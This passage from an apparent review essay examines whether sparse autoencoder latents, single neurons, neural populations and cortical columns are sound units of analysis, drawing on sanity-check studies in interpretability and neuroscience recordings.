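Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of comparison on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored the latents by *auto-interpretability*. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, describes what they have in common, and tries to predict from that description where else the latent is active. A latent is rated more interpretable when these predictions are more accurate.

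The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller ones. Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave every word a fresh random vector each time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance. The SAEs on random networks were therefore finding something real that did not come from training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens (words or pieces of words) activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. In random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" gets a high score because it is easy to describe, even though finding that word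 doesn't require an SAE.

The structure probably comes at least partly from the text. Any given word or concept is absent from most sentences, so the input to a network may already be a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set. This can be written as **x** = D**z**, where the columns of D are the vectors and most entries of **z** are zero. If a layer multiplies **x** by a random matrix W, the result is WD**z**, a sum of a few columns of WD with the same weights **z**. An SAE can find this structure whether or not the network does anything useful with it. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not say which effect matters more in language models.

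Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier comparisons that did find a difference between trained and random networks. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones, and Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. If so, the test is more informative when the input does not already contain the structure that researchers hope to find in the network.

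### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They built three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the decoder and the activation thresholds train as usual.
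- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but only until their cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

If the usual tests detect real features, a normal SAE should easily beat all three. In the headline results, the best restricted version scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal SAE. On *sparse probing*, which measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. In causal editing, researchers change latents to alter one fact in the model, such as making it place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. There the restricted version scored 0.73 against 0.72.

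The best restricted version varies. The figures are averages of three runs for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

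The tie on editing depends entirely on the soft-frozen decoder, which is not very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. In this 2,304-dimensional space, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within range of any of these latents. That is true if "within range" means a similarity of 0.8, but a latent may be useful at a lower similarity.

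The editing scores are also less impressive than they look. Each score averages how often the edit changes the right fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than no edit. On another model, Llama-3-8B, the test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 on editing, while the normal SAE scored 0.527.

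The auto-interpretability result has a similar weakness. The test depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three restricted versions have a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5).

Across several models, layers and types of SAE, the normal SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so it is too strong to say that the restricted SAEs "match" it. Still, it is surprising that an SAE with a random encoder gets 0.64 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues think this is partly because the dictionary is so large. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance, as some voxels did in the salmon's brain, and the test picks the best one.

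They also trained four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in real models, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

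The test was built so that features were the right unit, yet most of the SAEs still missed them, so a poor SAE alone does not show that features are the wrong unit. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where its restricted versions again came close to the normal one.

### When a tie counts against the test

When a unit and a random substitute get similar scores, either the unit is no better than random or the test cannot detect the difference. To find out which, researchers need to check whether something they already know to be good scores high on the test. The geneticists could use childhood trauma and the GWAS results for this check, and both showed up clearly in the kind of data where 5-HTTLPR did not. The tie between the candidate genes and their random substitutes therefore counted against the candidate genes.

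SAE researchers usually have no example known to be correct, and some of their tests have failed when they built one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and built a perfect one from those features. One test, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how well researchers can remove a bias from a classifier by deleting latents. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, this test and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, at least at some settings. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

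The tests that Korznikov and colleagues used did better in the audit but also have limits. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although those scores are averages over three runs. On the synthetic data, probing scores tended to rise with the quality of the SAE. But when the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 99 percent on single features, including some that matched the true features much less closely than others.

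Chanin concludes that researchers should fix the benchmarks. The most reliable test in the audit is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which suggests that better tests are possible. Even this version did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed only slightly.

Most of the replies from people who work on SAEs also blame the tests. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that several interpretability researchers accepted the result on random transformers but attributed part of it to how the automatic scoring worked. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

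Another defense is that latents work in groups, so tests of single latents underrate them. Korznikov and colleagues answer that even when a probe could use five latents, the normal SAE was only 3 to 8 percent ahead of the best restricted one. But their results support the defense slightly more than this suggests, because the gap was wider with five latents than with one in five of their six comparisons.

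However, if a test cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one, then the high scores that SAEs got on it in the past were not evidence for features either. Anyone who blames the tests therefore needs other evidence for features, for example from measurements like the range of tokens that activate a latent, which did distinguish the two networks.

The choice of substitute also matters because each tests a different claim. The commenter in the forum thread was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. A team that claims its latents are the network's own features has to rule this out by comparing them with latents from a network with random weights. An SAE with a frozen decoder would not rule it out, since it still uses the trained network's activations, but it is the right substitute for testing whether the directions an SAE learned are better than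 arbitrary ones.

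## Checking whether a unit keeps one job: single neurons and populations in the brain

A unit can beat every random substitute and still be wrong, because researchers may have studied it under only one set of conditions. To check for this, they describe what the unit does in one condition, then change the condition and use the same description to predict what the unit will do. If the prediction fails, they can add an exception to the description and try a third condition. If the unit is right, the corrected description should give better predictions each time.

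The new condition can be another task, another species or a later moment in the same movement. Neuroscientists have observed single neurons across many such changes, often while studying something else.

### How the single neuron became the unit of function

Researchers who follow the neuron doctrine usually describe what a cell responds to with a *tuning curve*, a graph of the cell's firing rate against some property of a stimulus or movement. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow extended the doctrine to perception. He proposed that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of highly selective neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names.

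The extreme version is the *grandmother cell*, a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a joke that neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, about a surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's troublesome mother. Neuroscientists kept using the term because it fitted what they were finding. Neurons were selective, similar neurons sat close together, and later stages of the visual system seemed to combine the outputs of earlier ones. A cell for a person seemed the natural next step after cells that detected edges and shapes.

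Nobody disproved the idea of grandmother cells. Barwich thinks it was too unclear to test, because researchers had not settled whether such a cell should also respond to a grandmother's voice or smell, or whether it stood for one grandmother or for grandmothers in general. They had not said which changes in conditions the description had to hold across. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose recordings from the visual cortex had contributed much to the success of single-cell research, doubted that grandmother cells existed but wrote that they had "no good alternative to offer".

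### Directional tuning in motor cortex

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached in different directions. Many cells fired most for one direction and progressively less as the reach turned away from it. A cosine describes such a cell well:

rate = b + k · cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b is its average rate and k is the size of the effect. If b is 20 spikes per second, k is 15 and the preferred direction is straight up, the cell fires at 35 spikes per second for upward reaches, 20 for sideways ones and 5 for downward ones. To predict a reach from many cells, the researchers drew an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, scaled it by how far the cell's firing was above or below its average rate, and added up the arrows. The sum, called the *population vector*, pointed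 close to the direction of the reach.

Although this method pools many neurons, its unit is still the single neuron, because every cell keeps its own fixed label. The method can work even when the labels are poor. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a 2022 review, notes that simple decoders of this kind stay accurate even though individual neurons behave very differently, possibly because the preferred directions are spread evenly and errors in individual cells largely cancel in the sum. Good decoding was therefore weak evidence that each cell had the job its label gave it.

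In other tasks the labels held up badly. Cells in motor cortex also seemed tuned to the hand's path and speed, and to muscle force and the turning force at joints, according to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), write the description that results as

r(t) = f(param₁(t), param₂(t), param₃(t) …)

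where r is one neuron's firing rate and the parameters are things like hand velocity and target position. The dots at the end are a warning sign. Whenever a new task shows that a cell depends on something else, researchers can add another parameter, and the longer description fits the data that prompted it. A long description is not damning in itself, since a neuron could have one complicated job. The question is whether the clause that researchers added for one task helps them predict the next.

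A second warning sign is what such descriptions leave out. During a single reach, the firing rate of a neuron in motor cortex may rise and fall several times, and the kind of reach for which it fires most may change. Someone who believes the cell represents direction is likely to treat all this as noise. Repeating the same reach tests this, because averaging divides random variation by the square root of the number of repeats but preserves real structure. Churchland and colleagues collected an average of 810 trials per neuron across 27 kinds of reach, or about 30 repeats of each. Averaging those repeats made random variation about 5.5 times smaller, but the irregularities remained.

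One of the smallest changes of condition gave the strongest evidence against the idea that a single neuron keeps one job. The monkeys saw where to reach, waited for a signal, and then moved. If a neuron represents the direction of the reach, it should prefer the same reaches during the wait and during the movement. Across neurons, the correlation between preferences in the two periods averaged nearly zero.

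### Two neurons in a state space

A *state space* has one axis for each neuron. The firing rates of all the neurons at one moment define a point in this space, and as the rates change, the point traces a path called a *population trajectory*. Here are the rates of two imaginary neurons during two reaches, in spikes per second.

| Time | Reach A: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Reach B: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
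| 0 ms | 40, 30 | 20, 30 |
| 100 ms | 30, 40 | 30, 20 |
| 200 ms | 20, 30 | 40, 30 |
| 300 ms | 30, 20 | 30, 40 |

Neuron 1 prefers reach A at the start, has no preference at 100 ms and prefers reach B at 200 ms. Neuron 2 goes through the same changes 100 ms later. The two reaches can't be distinguished at every moment from either neuron's activity alone, but they can from the activity of both together.

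The pair also follows a simple rule. If we subtract 30 from every rate, the point for reach A makes a quarter turn every 100 ms, moving from (10, 0) to (0, 10), then to (−10, 0) and (0, −10). Reach B starts on the opposite side and turns the same way. When neuron 1 is firing at 30, we can't tell from its rate alone whether it will rise or fall next, but we can if we also know neuron 2's rate. Neuron 1 is about to fall if neuron 2 is at 40, and about to rise if neuron 2 is at 20. A researcher who studied only neuron 1 would see the reversals but couldn't explain them.

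### Rotations during reaching

Churchland and colleagues looked for a rule of this kind in real recordings. They had 469 neurons recorded with single electrodes and 364 further recordings from implanted arrays, all from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. Each of their nine data sets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. They reduced each data set to the six strongest patterns of activity across its neurons, and then fitted the equation

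ẋ = Mx

where x is the state of the population in those six dimensions and ẋ is how fast it is changing. They restricted M to matrices that can only rotate the state. For the two imaginary neurons, such a matrix has zeros on its diagonal and two equal numbers with opposite signs off it, so that each neuron's activity drives the change in the other.

Population activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches went in opposite directions. The starting point of the rotation depended on the activity while the monkey waited, so activity in the waiting period helped predict activity during movement, which it had failed to do for single neurons. On average, the plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28 percent of the variance, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70 percent. Rotation is therefore a large part of these neurons' activity during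 a reach, but the rest needs another explanation.

The researchers also simulated neurons tuned to the velocity of the hand, with the same number of neurons, number of trials and noise as in the real recordings. The activity of these simulated populations did not rotate consistently. The same was true of simulated neurons that responded to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, even though their individual firing rates rose and fell several times, as those of real neurons do.

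Comparing fast and slow reaches gave a sharper test. If neurons represent the movement, their activity should unfold faster when the movement is faster, as most theories of motor cortex predict. Churchland and colleagues' model, in which rotations at fixed speeds add up to produce muscle activity, predicted no change in rotation speed. They trained two monkeys to reach quickly or slowly on instruction. The rotations were larger for fast reaches but slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second against 9.8 in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other. Two monkeys is a small sample, but in both the speed changed in the opposite direction from the one the tuning account predicted.

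### Tuned neurons with a delay

The failed simulations had left out a plausible feature of velocity-tuned neurons, which is that some lead the movement and others lag behind it. When Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, gave each simulated neuron its own delay, the population rotated. The delay complicates the description of a neuron, but it is a reasonable addition, so rotation alone could not decide between the two accounts.

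Michaels and colleagues then devised a test to distinguish tuning from population dynamics. They compared the real data with data in which they had shuffled, separately for each neuron, which reach each response belonged to, while keeping the overall relationships between neurons intact. The rotations depended specifically on the true assignment of responses to reaches in the recordings, but not in the tuned model. They conclude that a dynamical system, in which the population's current state determines what it does next, explains the recordings better than tuning does.

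Other researchers doubt that the rotations reveal much. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) argues that they appear whenever neurons reach their peak rates in a consistent order, whatever the neurons are computing. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes them to waves of activity that spread through the cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to control a model arm using feedback from the limb, and found that the rotations are also consistent with this kind of controller. Churchland and colleagues had already acknowledged that feedback shapes the activity, though it cannot explain the first 150 ms or so, before the hand moves.

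These objections weaken the claim that motor cortex generates the rotations by itself. They give little support for using the single neuron as the unit of analysis, because waves and feedback loops also involve many neurons acting together.

The population's behavior was less consistent when researchers changed the movement. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) recorded from the primary motor cortex while monkeys grasped objects, and several methods of analysis failed to find the dynamics seen in reaching. A supporter of the population view can reply that the population is still the right unit but does something else during a grasp. That may be true, but it adds a qualification to the description, as defenders of tuning did. The reply would be more convincing if supporters also predicted what the population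 does during a third kind of movement.

### Neurons whose preference depends on the task

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps an animal follow rules and switch between tasks, are at least as hard to label as those in motor cortex. Many respond to a combination of what the animal sees and its current task. This property, called *mixed selectivity*, resembles polysemanticity in artificial neurons.

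In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyzed 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In one version of the task the monkeys had to recognize the sequence, and in the other they had to reproduce it. The neurons' responses mixed information about the pictures, their order and the task in so many different ways that the responses looked disordered, but the team argued that this disorder was useful.

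Suppose an experiment combines two pictures with two rules, making four conditions, and that one neuron responds only to the picture and another only to the rule. In the state space of these two neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square. A cell that fires when a weighted sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold can only divide the square with a straight line. Of the 16 possible patterns of firing across the corners, a straight line can produce 14. The other two are the diagonals, such as firing only for picture 1 under rule 1 and picture 2 under rule 2. An animal needs one of these diagonal patterns if the right response to a picture reverses when the rule changes.

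Adding neurons that respond to a weighted sum of picture and rule does not help, because the four conditions still lie in a plane. But a neuron that fires only for picture 1 under rule 1 moves that condition out of the plane, which makes all 16 choices possible. Such a neuron has *nonlinear* mixed selectivity. The number of dimensions the conditions occupy matters more here than the label of any one cell.

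Rigotti and colleagues could read the task from the population without help from individually selective cells. They also found that the population's activity occupied fewer dimensions on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes. This correlation connects the number of dimensions to the monkeys' behavior, but it does not show that the loss of dimensions caused the mistakes.

A researcher who writes "this neuron codes for picture 1" will have to add "under rule 1", and probably another condition when the task changes again. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, a 2025 study, reports that the area handles sensory information differently depending on the animal's task. If so, a list of neurons' preferences from one task can't be assumed to hold in others.

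How many neurons behave this way is less certain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compared. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded to a mixture of number, order and decision, but others responded only to number or only to the decision, so some cells did have simple jobs, at least within that task. The researchers could also read the decision, "same" or "different", from the population with a method that worked on pairs of numbers it had not been fitted to, so the same description of the population held when the numbers changed.

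### The cortical column

Larger units can also do poorly on the same check. One example is the *cortical column*, a vertical band of neurons with similar responses that runs through all the layers of the cortex.

*The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how the idea of the column began. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The cells along each track usually responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as movement of a hair or pressure on the skin, at the same place on the body. When the electrode went in at 45 degrees, that place shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that the cells formed columns at most half a millimeter wide. He found no visible borders between them, and other scientists were so skeptical that some of his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper.

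Hubel and Wiesel then found columns in the visual cortex. The cells in some columns responded best to lines at the same angle, and those in others, called *ocular dominance columns*, responded best to input from the same eye. Mountcastle came to see the column as an elementary unit that performs the same computation throughout the cortex. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of this work and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

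If columns are a universal building block, they should appear in other areas and other species. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, collect evidence that they often do not. In the primary auditory cortex, maps of sound properties often occupy only some of the layers. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond strongly to lines at one angle, but these cells are not arranged in columns. Guinea pigs have barrels, the clusters of cells that correspond to whiskers in other rodents, but they do not explore with their whiskers as those rodents do. Cats have whiskers but no barrels.

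Squirrel monkeys provide the cleanest comparison because individuals of the same species differ. About 30 percent of those examined had no ocular dominance columns, and some others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, although their vision was intact. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, recorded from cells in nine squirrel monkeys and then labeled the tissue to see which animals had columns. They found that cells responding to only one eye can exist without the columns, so the cells evidently do not need columns to respond this way.

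The labeling method could have missed real columns. To check, Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, measured genes that switch on when neurons are active, which shows more directly which cells respond to which eye. They too found no ocular dominance columns in their squirrel monkeys.

Researchers long believed that rodents had no ocular dominance columns, as *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* (2024) recounts, but *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports something close to them in mice. Some older claims that a species lacks columns may therefore be wrong. The mouse result still does not establish the column as a universal unit. One model of how the columns develop predicts that they interact with the map of visual space, but the researchers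 could not confirm this in the mouse, so the structures may form differently there. Finding columns in another species also does not show what they do.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using the column as the building block of the cortex, though they can still study columns for other purposes, such as learning how the brain develops. As a possible replacement, they discuss the *canonical microcircuit*, a typical pattern of connections between types of neuron. A microcircuit has no fixed borders, so failing to find borders in the cortex is not a problem for it. But it has not yet passed the check that the column failed, because it is still unknown whether the same microcircuit occurs in all mammals.

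### The population doctrine and concept cells

Results like those from motor and prefrontal cortex led some neuroscientists to propose a new doctrine, which Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued for in 2019 and Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden applied to cognition in 2021. *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* (2024) defines it as the view that the activity of the population, not the single neuron, is "the essential unit of computation in the brain". That study recorded brain activity from people as they used rules that made events more or less predictable. The trajectory of activity in prefrontal cortex differed with the context, but the researchers could see this only when they analyzed many recording sites together.

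The best evidence for single neurons comes from *concept cells*. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. One patient had a neuron in the hippocampus that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name. The description "responds to Halle Berry" therefore held across a severe change of condition, since a photograph and a line of text have almost nothing in common as images. Preferred directions in motor cortex were not nearly as stable when conditions changed.

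A concept cell is still probably not a grandmother cell. If only one neuron in a million responded to Halle Berry, researchers who recorded from 100 neurons would find one about once in 10,000 attempts. They find such cells far more often, so many neurons probably respond to each familiar person. They also test each cell on only about a hundred pictures, so it could respond to many other people and things they never showed. Several concept cells might each have a stable description while recognition depends on the whole group.

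Neuroscientists still disagree about how general either kind of result is. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* (2022) discusses concept cells alongside the older idea of the brain as a "million-fold democracy", and considers the role of individual neurons in complex thought far from settled. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) treats it as already clear that networks do the coding.

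Haueis and Margulies suggest judging a concept by the goal researchers use it for, which fits this evidence better than choosing one unit for every purpose. Researchers can learn a good deal about how the hippocampus responds to a familiar person by studying one cell at a time. But predicting the next 200 ms of motor cortex activity during a reach requires a description of the population, and a grasp requires a different description.

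## Artificial neurons: a unit abandoned and then defended again

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023, can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. Many of these researchers still gave up the single neuron as a unit of analysis because of evidence that had built up between 2019 and 2023. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find that evidence, changed his mind. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence and could study neurons directly after all.

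### Why researchers gave up the neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an older image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to explain why. A feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. In *Zoom In*, an article they published with colleagues in 2020, they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

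For example, suppose each of four dog neurons responds at strength 1 to a different breed and at strength 0.5 to any car. A later neuron that adds all four responses and subtracts 1 outputs 0 for a single dog and 1 for a car. It can therefore detect a car, although none of the four is a car neuron.

This was the original example of superposition. If a network puts two things in one neuron only because they don't interfere, many other pairings would have worked about as well. Researchers then learn almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron, and they have to separate those things before they can study the network.

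Language models seemed to have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, described a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron in the paper scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI tried to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 and succeeded for only about 1.7 percent of them by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures as part of the case he now rejects.

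Anthropic also had a rival unit, the feature. Its researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a human rater who did not know which were which scored the features much higher than the neurons. This was a good comparison because the network and the rater stayed the same. Anthropic announced that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

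Some of the evidence from 2023 was more favorable to neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* started from concepts instead of neurons. It trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time to look for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and reported "a tremendous amount of interpretable structure" in the neurons. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since even 1.7 percent of GPT-2's neurons is enough to cover many concepts. But someone who read only one of the two studies would have judged the neuron as a unit very differently depending on which one it was.

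The inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition was also weaker than it looked. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their toy models was whether the predictions fitted what researchers had observed about polysemanticity. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so these observations could not establish that superposition was the cause.

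### Cammarata's reversal

If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should have read it out, as in the example with four dogs. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization. He says the circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

The missing reader is the essay's best argument, because the superposition account predicted a reader and researchers could check for one. Its absence rules out one famous example of superposition but does not show that other networks lack it.

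Cammarata explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. An explanation like this is easy to produce afterwards, since almost any two objects have some shape in common. But it also predicts that the neuron should respond to other V shapes, and that it should respond less to a cat or a car if researchers cover the V.

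Cammarata blames the illegible last layer on the network's design, and says that weak tools made it look even worse. Engineers have since changed how they build deep networks, to help the later layers learn. When he trained a version of InceptionV1 with these changes, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars.

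These experiments count against the explanation that a shortage of neurons caused the mess. If it had, a network of the same size trained on the same data should have stayed messy, and smaller networks should have been messier still, but neither happened. The researchers who gave up on that layer were still partly right. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers again came out messy, so the neuron was a poor unit for that part of that network whatever tools they used.

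He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, then extends again from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, but following its development would show how each step led to the next.

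Enough small steps can connect almost anything to anything, so this explanation needs a test it could fail. Researchers could show people a neuron's main function and two possible offshoots, one real and one from a different neuron. If networks combine things arbitrarily, people should pick the real offshoot about half the time. Researchers could also check saved copies of a network from different stages of training, where "diy" should appear before "do it yourself" if the explanation is right.

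Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with related offshoots does not have one simple meaning. Someone who labeled this one "iy" and used it to monitor a model would be surprised by "do it yourself". Such surprises should be easier to find than those caused by superposition, because they should be near what the researcher already knows.

### What counts as one job

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

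A *pole* is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in question are the hidden units of a language model's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Each neuron makes a simple contribution to the model's running state:

contribution = *a* · **w**

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input, and **w** is a vector fixed by training. In modern models *a* can be strongly positive or negative, so the neuron can push along **w** or in the opposite direction. Treating the two directions separately is reasonable, but it changes the unit of analysis from the neuron to the pole. A neuron that responds to tax law when positive and to football when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and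 even in those neurons the two jobs may be unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on how far into the weak activations researchers look. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An imaginary neuron of this kind is active on 100 passages.

| Topic | Passages | Activation on each |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 20 | 10 |
| Other ships | 30 | 3 |
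| Steam engines | 30 | 1 |
| Recipes | 20 | 0.5 |

The next table gives the share of the neuron's activity that fits its main job under different rules.

| Rule | Main job is "the Titanic" | Main job is "ships" |
|---|---|---|
| Count every passage equally | 20% | 50% |
| Weight passages by activation | 61% | 88% |
| Count only activations above 5 | 100% | 100% |

With a pass mark of 80 percent, the same neuron counts as having one job under three of the six combinations but not under the other three. Cammarata's example of the second choice is whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He doubts that a single score matters much and included one because early reviewers wanted a number.

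He may be right that the exact figure is unimportant for understanding how networks learn, but it matters for the claim that neurons are usable units. Before relying on the 90 percent figure, a researcher needs to know which rule produced it and whether the activations it leaves out affect what the model does.

A neuron can also score high on auto-interpretability while responding to more than one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting polysemantic neurons into subunits, gives two examples from the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters). One neuron scored 0.93 but responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another scored 0.79 and responded to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

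### Weak activations and predictions

On November 10, 2026, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a companion paper that measured more of this directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists three results that would have counted against neurons: single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or might have descriptions too vague to predict when they fire. The team tested for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

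To test whether weak activations matter, the team removed the weakest 92.2 percent of all activations on each run. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2, in the usual logarithmic units, the model would give the correct token a probability about 6 percent lower on average. This supports focusing on strong activations in ordinary text.

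But an average can hide damage to rare behavior. Suppose a behavior involves one token in 10,000, and removing the weak activations triples the loss on those tokens. The average loss would rise by only about 0.02 percent. Someone looking for a rare, dangerous behavior therefore cannot infer from the average that the weak activations are safe to ignore.

Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's strong activations into *modes*, groups in which the neuron does the same thing as part of the same circuit. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more effect than the rest. They then had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

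- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
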